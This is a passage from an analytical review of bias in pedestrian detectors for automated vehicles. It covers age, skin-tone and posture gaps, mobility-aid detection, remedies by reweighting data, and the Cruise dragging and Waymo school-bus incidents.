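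The average also combines two opposite patterns. At night, the gap widened by 6 to 14 points for all four general-purpose detectors but narrowed for three of the four pedestrian detectors. The same split appears when comparing low-contrast with high-contrast images. The pedestrian detectors already missed about half or more of the adults at night, which left less room for them to miss children more often. The general-purpose detectors are probably the better guide to a usable system, and darkness does seem to worsen their detection of children more than of adults. Rain barely affected the average gap, but the rainy images included only about 20 children.

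Overall, the detectors missed women 1.19 points more often than men, a difference that was not significant. At night the difference was 3.37 points, and it was significant for six of the eight detectors.

### The 7.5-point gap that disappeared

Li and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 5 August 2023 under the title *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*. It reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. In the revised results, detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, by an average of 0.44 points.

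Only the skin-tone result changed substantially between the first version and the revision. The amount of data can't explain this change, because the King's College London press release on the first version describes eight detectors and more than 8,000 images, which matches the revised paper. The age gap was nearly 20 points in the press release and 20.14 points after the revision.

An error in one detector's results is also an unlikely cause. A single detector's gap would have to change by about 64 points to move the average of eight detectors from 7.52 points against darker-skinned people to 0.44 points against lighter-skinned people. The revision must have affected several detectors. That suggests the cause was a step common to all of them, such as how the software matched their boxes to the people with skin-tone labels, but this is a guess. The revised paper's discussion of threats to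 its validity does not mention the earlier figure.

The finding about low light also reversed. According to the press release, the bias against darker-skinned people grew significantly in low light and low contrast. In the revised results for night, the detectors missed 47.17% of lighter-skinned people and 44.01% of darker-skinned people.

The revision left an inconsistency in the introduction to *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, which still refers to "significant bias across different age and skin tone groups" a few lines before it gives the skin-tone gap as 0.44%. The paper's final title, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, does not mention skin. Li and colleagues used that title when they presented the paper at a software-engineering conference in June 2025.

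The university's press release still gives the older 7.5% figure without a correction and attributes the gap largely to skewed training images. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) cites the first version as evidence that older detectors are more likely to miss people with darker skin. Anyone who reads only these sources would reasonably believe that the gap is large and that researchers know its cause.

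The revised result closely matches the appendix by Wilson and colleagues because both use images of the same people. Li's study has 2,724 and 789 skin-tone labels, exactly the counts that Wilson's team obtained for the BDD100K training images. On those images, Wilson's eight detectors scored 2.5 points better on darker-skinned people at 50% overlap. Li's four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people 2.5 points more often. The measures differ, but both show better detection of darker-skinned people, and three of the four gaps in Li's study are statistically significant.

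The average gap is near zero because the general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, while most of the pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people slightly more often. Neither difference is a sound basis for a claim about cars. The pedestrian detectors evidently worked badly on BDD100K, since they missed between 43% and 65% of people who were large in the image. The small gap for the general-purpose detectors might come from where the two groups were standing or what was behind them.

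These results are also limited to people who appear large in the images of one American dataset. A gap could still exist for people farther away, whose skin tone the annotators could not judge.

### A newer type of detector

Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR, a transformer-based detector, on FACET, a set of 32,000 photographs in which annotators had recorded people's perceived skin tone on a ten-step scale. At every level of artificial image darkening, DETR found people with the lightest skin most often and people with the darkest skin least often. It still generally found lighter-skinned people more often when the researchers drew 1,000 images for each skin tone, so the larger number of lighter-skinned people in the test set did not cause the gap.

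When Pathiraja and colleagues kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin-tone label, the result reversed, and DETR found darker-skinned people more often. It still assigned higher confidence to the lighter-skinned people it found. The researchers suggest that the mix of people in a scene affects how the detector distributes its boxes. Photographs with only one skin tone also probably contain fewer people, which may have affected the result because crowds make detection harder. In either case, something other than skin tone influenced the comparison.

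They used a driving simulator, Carla, to control for such influences. In each experiment, they filled a virtual town with one type of pedestrian in one weather condition and collected about 1,000 images. Skin tone and gender made little difference, but the detector consistently did worse on children. Clothing covered all but the simulated people's faces and hands, and the skin-tone comparison used only one character for each tone. The test was small, but it supports the view that a detector that uses the whole body is unlikely to depend much on skin.

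There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested the effects of posture and occlusion in 2025, but not age or skin tone. The final paper by Li's team appeared in the same period, but it used detectors that were already several years old. A newer detector could well have a smaller age gap, but the available studies don't show whether it does.

### Whether size explains the age gap

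Children are shorter than adults, so their boxes are smaller at the same distance. Feifel and colleagues give a height of about 190 pixels for an adult 22 metres away. If that adult is 1.75 metres tall, a 1.2-metre child at the same distance is about 130 pixels tall, the same as an adult about 32 metres away.

None of the real-image studies of age compares children with adults of the same height in pixels. Brandão used only people near the camera, partly to separate the effect of age from that of box size. Li's team excluded anyone under 50 pixels, but the remaining children still had smaller boxes than the adults. By the estimate above, a 50-pixel limit admits adults up to about 84 metres away and children up to about 57 metres.

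A better test needs no new images, since Li and colleagues have released their labels. Sort everyone into bands by box height. Let $c_b$ be the share of children whose boxes fall in band $b$, and let $a_b$ be the adult miss rate in that band. Then

$$m^* = \sum_b c_b\,a_b$$

is the miss rate children would have if the detector treated them exactly like adults of the same size. If $m^*$ is close to the children's actual miss rate, size is a sufficient explanation. If it is much lower, something else about children must matter, such as their posture, their proportions or their scarcity in the training set.

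The published totals constrain the size explanation. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.12% of adults and 26.57% of children. The size bands in which it missed at least 26.57% of adults can contain no more than 19% of all adults, because otherwise its overall adult miss rate would be higher. For size to explain the whole gap, many of the children would have to fall in those bands. This is possible, since children's boxes are small, but it would take a calculation to check.

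The simulation by Pathiraja and colleagues comes closest to a matched comparison. They divided the boxes into three bands by area, as a stand-in for distance, and found no difference in confidence between children and adults in the nearest band. This favours size as the explanation. However, they averaged confidence only over people the detector had found, so a child it missed did not lower the score. Counting the children missed in each band would have been more informative.

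Brandão's results are weak evidence that training data matter too. Six methods trained on both INRIA and Caltech images had an average age gap of 10 points, compared with 4 points for the 21 methods trained on INRIA alone. Two others, whose training set he lists as "INRIA+", did better on children than on adults. The methods also differed in design, so it would take a controlled experiment to tell whether the training data caused these differences.

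Matching on height alone would not remove the effect of posture. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, for example, found that detectors are biased against people seen from the side.

If size is the cause, developers would gain more from a detector that works better on small figures than from thousands of new pictures of children. The case for collecting those pictures would be much stronger if a gap remained between children and adults of equal height.

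### From research detectors to commercial cars

Jie Zhang, a member of Li's team, said in the King's College London release that carmakers don't publish the details of their pedestrian software but usually build on the same open-source systems. She was "quite sure" that their systems therefore share the bias. That is too confident, because a company can start from a public design and then train it on its own images, with different cameras and labelling rules, and any of these could change the gap. Even among the public designs in the study, miss rates for adults ranged from 5% to 45%.

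For the same reason, the averages of 43.89% and 23.75% are not estimates for any car on the road. No company would choose a detector that misses 45% of unobstructed adults. Commercial systems are presumably more like the best research detectors, which had much lower miss rates but a larger relative disadvantage for children. The direction of the age gap is therefore more likely than its size to carry over to commercial systems.

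Brandão points out that a moving car's cameras capture many images of the same pedestrian as the car approaches, and that most automated cars also carry lidar. If detectors miss children because they look small, repeated images should help, since a child's height in pixels doubles when the distance halves. But a child who is 130 pixels tall at 22 metres only reaches 260 pixels at 11 metres, when a car travelling at 30 km/h can no longer stop in time.

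Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should not directly increase its misses the way it does for cameras. But children are harder for lidar to detect, because the number of laser pulses that return from a person depends roughly on the visible area of the body. A 1.2-metre child with an adult's proportions has about 47% of the area of a 1.75-metre adult, and so would return about half as many pulses.

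In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) retrained standard detectors that use lidar on every labelled class in nuScenes, including those that the usual benchmark merges or leaves out. CenterPoint, a lidar detector, had an average precision of 0.1 out of 100 for children. Combining sensors does not automatically solve the problem. CCF, a 2026 detector that uses both cameras and lidar, scored 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones, which include children, strollers and debris.

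These scores overstate the danger to a child in the road. If the detector marks a child in the right place but labels the child an adult, the standard score counts an error, although the car has still detected a person and can brake. Ma and colleagues therefore propose a second score that penalises such confusions less than complete misses. CenterPoint's 0.1 is a standard score, so it can't be compared with the miss rates in Li's study or read as the share of children found.

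Their remedy is to run separate camera and lidar detectors and combine the results. Lidar locates objects accurately, and the camera is better at recognising them. The method scored 57.0 across all classes, about 10 points above CCF. Developers can also train the camera detector on large image collections that have no matching lidar data, which makes it easier to find examples of rare classes.

After the car has detected someone, it can still matter whether that person is a child or an adult. A planner that predicts an adult will wait at the kerb may need to predict something else for a child.

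## Are unusual postures and mobility aids missed more often?

Posture affects how often detectors miss people, and many of the people missed more often are standing in ordinary ways. In the largest study of the question, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found higher miss rates for people with their legs together, with straight elbows or seen from the side. The evidence on wheelchair users is more limited, but it shows that detectors can learn to find them. The usual benchmarks are nearly useless for measuring how often detectors miss people lying in the road, because they leave most of these people out.

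### Posture calculated from joints

Khoshkdahan and colleagues used street images in which annotators had marked 17 points on each body, including joints hidden from view, and recorded which way the body faced. Software worked out the posture of all 194,909 people from those points. It counted the legs as together if neither knee bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs spread apart towards the feet by no more than 10 degrees. It counted an elbow as bent only if the forearm turned at least 90 degrees away from the line of the upper arm, so an elbow counted as "straight" could be bent by nearly 90 degrees.

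Five of the eight detectors were pedestrian detectors trained on CityPersons. Two were versions of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose detector, trained on COCO's everyday photographs. The eighth was the smaller of those two, trained further on CityPersons.

The table gives averages at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The miss rates are calculated from the published gaps, each group's share of the people, and the overall miss rate of 22.5%.

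| Group | Share of people | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legs apart or a knee bent | 61.1% | 19.8% |
| Legs together | 38.9% | 26.6% |
| An elbow bent | 25.3% | 18.8% |
| Elbows straight | 74.7% | 23.7% |
| Seen from behind | 30.1% | 19.2% |
| Seen from the front | 38.6% | 22.5% |
| Seen from the side | 31.3% | 25.5% |

With this many people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's $h$, a measure of the distance between two miss rates that does not grow with the sample:

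$$h = 2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{m_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{m_2}\right|$$

The average effect size was 0.16 for leg position, 0.12 for elbow position, 0.07 for side versus front views and 0.15 for side versus back views. By the usual convention 0.2 is a small effect, so these are very small. They still matter on the road, because detectors missed people with their legs together about a third more often than everyone else, and many of those people are presumably standing at a kerb. People seen from the side are often crossing in front of the car.

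Size in the image does not explain the gaps. When the researchers kept only people more than 110 pixels tall, about half the sample, every gap kept its direction and the averages moved by less than 1.5 points. This check is coarser than matching people by height, but there is less reason to expect height in the image to vary with posture than with age.

A better detector has smaller gaps in percentage points, but not necessarily in proportion. Khoshkdahan and colleagues report that Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors, had a legs gap of only 1.7 points. By the same calculation as in the table, it missed 6.7% of people with their legs together and 5.0% of the rest, again a difference of about a third.

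### When the common posture does worse

Only two of the five comparisons, legs and front against side views, fit the idea that detectors fail simply because examples are scarce. In the other three, detectors missed the more common posture or view more often. Straight elbows made up three quarters of the sample, but every detector missed them more often than bent ones. Detectors also missed people seen from the front more often than people seen from behind, although front views were more common. They missed side views most often, although these were slightly more common than back views.

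Those shares describe the test images, not the training images. CityPersons also shows European streets, so its pedestrians probably hold their arms in much the same way. COCO could be different, since people in everyday photographs are often eating, playing a sport or holding something.

Training on more street images, from CityPersons, narrowed two of the smaller YOLOv12's posture gaps, roughly as one would expect if examples matter. Its elbow gap fell from 7.1 to 3.2 points and its legs gap from 11.4 to 5.4. But it still did worse on the more common arm posture, and the added training apparently widened its gap between side and front views, from 0.3 to 4.0 points.

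None of these postures is rare in the training data. If a quarter of the people in the CityPersons training set have a bent elbow, that is nearly 5,000 examples. Under the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues, the part of the error that depends on a group's own examples should be small with that many examples, and any remaining difference probably comes from the part that more data doesn't reduce. So we can learn little from these results about postures with five examples or none, but they do show that a posture can be hard to detect even with thousands of examples.

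The most likely explanation is the outline. A person standing with legs together and arms down is shaped like a vertical bar, as are the lamp posts and tree trunks common on streets. A stride or a bent arm gives the person an outline that these objects don't have. If this is right, a disproportionate share of detectors' false positives should be posts and trunks, which would be easy to check.

The scoring rule could also contribute. A predicted box of the right size fails the 50% overlap test if it is off to one side by more than a third of its width. For a person 100 pixels tall, that allows an error of about 14 pixels if the box is 41 pixels wide but only about 8 if it is 25 wide, so the same error is more likely to count as a miss for a narrow figure. But this probably explains less than half of the legs gap. With no confidence threshold, the only misses are people without a well-fitting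 box, and the average gap is 2.6 points. It grows to 6.8 at a threshold of 0.25, so most of the gap at that threshold seems to come from low confidence.

### Legs together, or legs hidden?

Hidden joints had a much larger effect than posture. The average miss rate rose by 21.1 points when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, by 12.2 points for a wrist, elbow or shoulder, and by 4.7 points for an eye, ear or the nose.

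The comparison with the head is weak evidence that detectors have learned something like "upright shape with two legs", which would make them more likely to miss wheelchair users. A nose is hidden whenever someone faces away, even though the detector can still see the whole head, whereas a hidden ankle more often means that a parked car covers a large part of the body.

Some people counted as missed may have been detected, because the datasets draw boxes differently. COCO's boxes enclose only the visible part of a person, while the EuroCity annotators estimated the full body. If a COCO-trained detector correctly marks the top 40% of someone behind a car, its box overlaps too little with the full-body box, and the person counts as missed. The smaller YOLOv12's results are consistent with this. With no threshold, a hidden left ankle raised its miss rate by 13.2 points before it trained on CityPersons,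 whose boxes cover the whole body. After that training, the increase was only 2.9 points.

This may also undermine the result about legs. An annotator who can't see someone's legs has to guess where the knees and ankles are, and might well draw the legs straight and parallel. In that case, the "legs together" group would contain unusually many people whose legs are hidden. To produce the whole 6.8-point gap, the share of people with hidden ankles would have to differ by about 30 percentage points between the two groups.

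The published figures give this suspicion some support. Across the eight detectors, the size of the legs gap correlates at about 0.95 with the penalty for a hidden left ankle, but at only about 0.5 with the overall miss rate. Eight detectors tested on the same images are limited evidence. Repeating the comparison on people with both ankles visible would settle the question, and the necessary labels already exist.

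### What detectors can learn about mobility aids

Liu and colleagues divided the people in PMMA, their Montréal car-park dataset, into nine categories, most involving wheelchairs or walkers. They further trained seven detectors, already trained on COCO, on PMMA and tested them. The table gives average precision at 50% overlap for the three best detectors overall.

| Category | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR |
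|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 66.2 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Cane user | 16.2 | 16.6 | 26.0 |
| Person walking with a walker | 46.9 | 71.6 | 33.1 |
| Person resting with a walker | 79.5 | 77.7 | 73.1 |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 88.9 | 86.4 | 87.7 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 39.5 | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| Wheelchair user and pusher together | 98.3 | 97.1 | 94.8 |
| The pusher alone | 92.3 | 95.9 | 89.8 |
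| The pushed wheelchair user alone | 97.6 | 97.3 | 93.3 |

All three scored higher on wheelchair users than on people walking unaided. Sharma and colleagues' detectors also did well on disabled people. These results count against the idea that a wheelchair makes someone inherently hard to detect.

The low scores for cane users are mostly not alarming. As with children labelled as adults, the score counts a wrong label as an error, and the detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians who had no aid, since a cane is thin and easy to overlook. A car that makes this mistake may overestimate how fast the person can cross. The same confusion lowers the score for ordinary pedestrians, so wheelchair users score higher in the table partly because wheelchairs are distinctive, not because the detectors overlooked fewer of them.

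These results also come from detectors trained on almost the same scene. Both test clips were filmed from camera positions used in training and show the same small set of aids. The camera stood on a four-metre pole, so it looked down on people, unlike a car's camera. The study shows that existing detectors can learn these categories when given thousands of labelled frames, but it does not measure how often a detector without that training misses a wheelchair user.

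PMMA could help answer that question. Testers could run the COCO-trained versions of the detectors on the same images before any further training and count how many people in each category the detectors mark as a person at all. The test would still cover only seven aids in one car park, but it would measure recognition by an ordinary detector, which is what matters for a car whose developers never collected such images.

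### People who are crouching or lying down

The posture study gives no separate result for crouching because its software put anyone with a bent knee in the same group as people walking. A crouching child would therefore count among the people whom detectors found most easily. The study also didn't record anyone's build. If narrow outlines are harder to detect, heavier people might be slightly easier to find, but that is speculation.

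Lying down is a bigger problem, because a minimum box height removes most of the relevant cases. At 22 metres, roughly the stopping distance at 30 km/h, the standing adult in Feifel and colleagues' estimate is about 190 pixels tall. If the same adult lies across the road and the body is 30 centimetres deep, the box is only about 33 pixels tall. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used only people whose boxes were taller than 60 pixels. With a similar camera, a person lying down would reach that height at about 12 metres, and would reach the 50-pixel limit in the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons at about 14 metres.

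The filters make sense for standing people, since a very short box usually means someone far away. But someone on the ground has a short box even when close, so the filters exclude them at the distances where detection would still be useful. Testers could instead select people by their distance from the car, which lidar can measure.

Developers could also generate examples of the missing postures. Liu and colleagues mention SynPoses, a method for producing synthetic people in varied and complex poses. Its creators designed it because real datasets contain so few of these poses.

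### The wheelchair that moves backwards

The best-known story about a mobility aid and a driving model comes from Jutta Treviranus, director of the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), she described a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, looking over his shoulder and moving faster than most people walk. She predicted that automated vehicles would misunderstand him, as many passers-by already did, but at that point she reported no test of the prediction.

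Treviranus described the test in an article posted in October 2018, which *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) quotes at length. She showed footage of a friend, this time a woman, to models meant to guide automated vehicles, and "they all chose to run her over". She heard that the models were immature and could not yet recognise people in wheelchairs. When she returned to test improved versions, they "ran her over with greater confidence". She could "only presume" that they had learned how wheelchairs usually move and predicted that this one would go the other way.

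No vehicle hit anyone. Treviranus's quoted account omits whose models these were, how many she tried and what output counted as running someone over. It also mentions no comparison with a wheelchair user moving forwards, so we can't tell whether the direction of travel caused the failure. Later versions are firmer than her own words. *Addressing disability and ableist bias in AVs*, from the American disability rights group DREDF, says the system failed to recognise the woman as a person, whereas Treviranus guessed that the improved models recognised the wheelchair and mispredicted its path. DREDF rightly calls the evidence anecdotal.

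Her explanation is still plausible. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 wheelchairs move the way their users face. A model trained on 100,000 wheelchairs will estimate that share more precisely than one trained on 1,000, which justifies more confidence in its forecast, but it will still mispredict the direction of the woman moving backwards.

Footage of people who travel backwards might solve this problem, though more footage with the same mix of wheelchairs wouldn't. Whittaker and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude that no amount of additional data can solve it. Software could also calculate a person's direction from successive positions, as it could have in Tempe.

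### The woman under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the pedestrian signal when a human-driven car hit her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. Cruise, which operated the robotaxi, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical root cause.

Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), so the first impact did not result from a failure to recognise a pedestrian. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

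The failure to locate her came afterwards. Carrier Management (2024) reports that once she fell, only her legs were still in the lidar's view. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, so after a first stop the car pulled away towards the kerb, its planned response to such a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The car did not need to move, since it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but it had its own location wrong, according to the Reuters story *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*.

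Her feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Exponent found no fault in the sensors. According to a passage of its review quoted by The Autopian, a car website, the front wheel was on top of her about 0.23 seconds after contact, and the car first stopped at about 1.78 seconds. Recognising her legs after the impact would therefore have been too late to keep the wheel off her, but early enough to prevent the dragging. The Autopian adds that the car eventually stopped because her body had caused technical faults, not because the software had recognised her.

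Almost no training set would include a pair of legs sticking out from under the camera car, so a coverage gap may have contributed. But the reported findings attribute the dragging to the misread collision, the location error and the decision to move, not to training data. However, Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes (2024) that both outside reviews, by Exponent and by the law firm that investigated Cruise's conduct, excluded the company's safety engineering practices.

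One possible remedy was better recognition of partly hidden bodies. Another was a rule that the car stay put after hitting a tracked pedestrian until someone had confirmed where that person was. The car had tracked the pedestrian up to the moment of impact and then lost her, which was a good reason to suspect that she was underneath. The rule would not have required the software to recognise her legs.

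## Does adding examples close a gap once it is found?

In controlled experiments, adding examples or giving them extra weight usually helps the neglected group, but the gap may narrow without closing, and another may widen. Waymo's attempt to fix its cars' failures around stopped school buses is the best-documented repair of a known failure on public roads. Most of the incidents that US regulators identified happened after the fix. However, the fix changed how the software ranked two goals, and nobody has established that missing examples caused the failures, so the case isn't evidence that extra examples fail.

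### Three ways to count the same errors

Suppose developers discover that their detector misses too many wheelchair users, who make up 1% of the people in their data. Retraining can produce any of three models, depending on what they choose to minimise.

| Model | Walkers missed | Wheelchair users missed | Ordinary average | Balanced average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 5.35% | 22.5% | 40% |
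| B | 6% | 15% | 6.09% | 10.5% | 15% |
| C | 14% | 14% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 14% |

Ordinary training favours A. Balanced sampling, which shows the model as many wheelchair users as walkers, favours B. Training for the worst-off group favours C, but C is hard to defend because, among 10,000 people, it finds only one more wheelchair user than B and misses 792 more walkers.

Even B misses more people in total than A, because it finds 25 more wheelchair users but misses 99 more walkers. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much one values an equal chance of being seen, and no training method can settle that. The developers can get B without giving the two groups equal weight. B overtakes A once wheelchair users supply about 3.8% of the total weight, roughly four times their natural share.

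A model can sometimes improve on one group without getting worse on another. When Wilson and colleagues gave darker-skinned pedestrians three times the weight in training, scores rose for both darker- and lighter-skinned pedestrians. Adding images is more likely than reweighting to have this effect, because new images add information.

### Why extra weight can wear off

Most of the standard methods date from before 2023, and the early results were discouraging. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced a network early in training but mattered less and less as training went on. The reason lies in the sum that determines each update:

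$$\nabla L = \sum_i w_i\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on example $i$ and $\nabla \ell_i$ is the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest. A large network can eventually fit every training example. Each $\nabla \ell_i$ is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 100 makes little difference.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) found the same problem with worst-group training. One of their tests used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Of 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network that had memorised all 4,795 made no errors on those 56, so the method had no worse-performing group to focus on, although the network still did badly on new pictures of waterbirds on land.

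They stopped the network from memorising by either penalising large weights more strongly or ending training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

Those gains are large, but the bird test is a favourable case because the other pictures contained plenty of waterbirds, and the network only had to stop relying on the background. A detector that has seen 56 wheelchair users can't learn everything about how other wheelchair users look from pictures of people walking.

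Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that simple balancing often does about as well as more elaborate methods. Developers can balance the data by repeating scarce examples or discarding common ones. With 200,000 walkers and 400 wheelchair users, repetition shows the model each wheelchair user 500 times per pass, which makes it more likely to memorise those examples, while discarding removes 99.8% of the walkers.

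Balancing is even harder with street images because a detector trains on whole scenes. CityPersons averages seven people per image, so if one person in every image used a wheelchair, wheelchair users would still make up only a seventh of the people shown.

Nearly all these methods require someone to name the group first. *Just Train Twice* (2021) partly avoids this by training a model, finding the examples it got wrong and giving them extra weight in a second round. That closed 75% of the difference between ordinary training and worst-group training, but the researchers still used group labels on a small validation set to tune it. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter most for choosing which model to keep. A team that has never thought of people who propel their wheelchairs backwards has no labels for them, and if its data contain no one who does this, the second round has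 no such examples to give extra weight.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Results from newer experiments are more mixed. Training on extra images of old patients did not improve the chest X-ray model that Alloula and colleagues tested, so a developer who has found a gap can't assume that more examples of the missing kind will close it.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues came closest to a repair experiment on pedestrians. Their extra street-scene training narrowed some of YOLOv12's posture gaps and widened another. They didn't add images of any particular posture, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether adding examples fills a specific gap. But it shows why a team should measure every group again after each round of training, not only the group it meant to help.

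Larger pre-trained models might shrink the gaps without anyone having to identify them. The research on models trained with captioned pictures, on children and on rare nuScenes classes doesn't show whether this happens, because none of those studies varied the amount of pre-training and then counted how many children or wheelchair users the models missed.

That experiment would need to compare the ratio of the groups' miss rates as well as the difference in percentage points. If a bigger model halves every group's miss rate, the difference also halves, but the neglected group's miss rate is still the same multiple of the others'.

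### The school buses that Waymo's cars passed

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign, was extended. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

A media report of this led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

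The concept at issue here is "stopped school bus with active signals" rather than "pedestrian", and it looks like a natural place for a coverage gap. School buses are common, but a car meets one with its stop arm out only at certain hours, and the arm means something different from a stop sign on a post. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Carnegie Mellon safety engineer Koopman wrote that he would expect end-to-end machine learning to have trouble with comparatively rare situations that have their own rules. He added that nobody outside the investigation knew the root cause.

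Waymo, which recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025, gave a different explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file. Waymo's software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the system sometimes treated a car that was yielding to a school bus as if it were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to get out of the way.

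On this account, the car had detected the bus, since it was yielding to it, and the error came later, when one goal overrode another. The fix gave staying stopped for a bus with active signals priority over keeping out of the way. The same update included other, unspecified improvements around school buses. The main repair, like some of Uber's changes after Tempe, was to a stage after detection.

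Training data could still have played a part, since Waymo didn't say whether the new prediction method was a retrained model or what data it was trained on. But according to Waymo, the old feature had caused no such behaviour before the August release, so a software change introduced the failure. A fleet's earlier miles are poor evidence about a case like that, because the cars drove them with different software.

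### Nineteen violations and twelve citations

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The company decided on 30 October to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release, and installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin Independent School District in Texas also counted violations, using cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

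Five of the 19 incidents came after a letter of 5 November in which, according to Austin ISD, Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. The district took this as proof that the updates weren't working, but installation wasn't finished until 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software.

Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations. Some of the difference may be because not every violation leads to a citation that the company has received and analysed. If that doesn't explain the difference, Waymo's cars were passing buses for more than one reason, and fixing one cause would leave the others.

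The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). The restriction would have protected children whatever was causing the cars to pass stopped buses, but it would have removed about eight hours of service a day. Waymo believed its update had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

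### Gathering data with the school district

Waymo collected more school-bus data in Austin. In a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), the company described a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" with the district and said it was still reviewing what it had learned. The choice of light patterns suggests Waymo thought trouble recognizing the signals might be part of the problem, though a careful company might collect such data anyway.

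In the statement, Waymo also claimed "material improvement", but dated it from the software update, not the data collection. It gave no figures for either and didn't say whether it had trained any model on the new recordings. So the one known attempt in this case to add examples has no published result.

The district's counts are too small to show whether Waymo's update reduced violations. By mid-January the district had recorded 24, five more than on 20 November. Allowing for Thanksgiving and the winter break, those five came in about four and a half weeks of school. The old rate of 1.5 a week would predict nearly seven in that time, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a third of the time. Four of the five, three in December and one on 12 January, certainly came after Waymo had updated every car.

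It is also unclear whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers. Waymo received about 0.3% of the more than 7,000 violations the district had issued. An assistant chief of the district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of those who received one violation never received a second. That comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a fleet passes many more buses than any single driver does. Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

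Both sides need to know how many times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each vehicle. It also asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped buses and what role its remote staff play.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

The remote staff's role became important a few weeks later. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The road had two through lanes each way and no divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

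Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. Another vehicle went by in the lane beside the Waymo car. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including Waymo's, and none hit anyone.

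Shepardson wrote that the passing vehicles prompted the car to send its question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. It would be useful to know whether Shepardson is right, because a system that treats other drivers' behaviour as evidence about the signals will be misled on streets where many of them break the law.

The prompt suggests that the system was uncertain about the signals, which is consistent with a coverage gap. But the car had stopped, and the incident would have ended harmlessly if it had stayed there. The guarantee of the "Knows What It Knows" framework assumes that the human's answer is right. Here the software responded sensibly to its uncertainty, but the human's answer was wrong.

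More training examples might have removed the need to ask a remote worker, but they would not have made the worker's answer more reliable. Suppose a fleet sends 100 such questions each school day and workers wrongly answer "No" to one in 200. A car would then wrongly pass a bus every other school day, on average. If two workers had to answer independently and agree before the car moved, that would fall to once in 400 school days, though two people looking at the same poor video are likely to make the same mistake.

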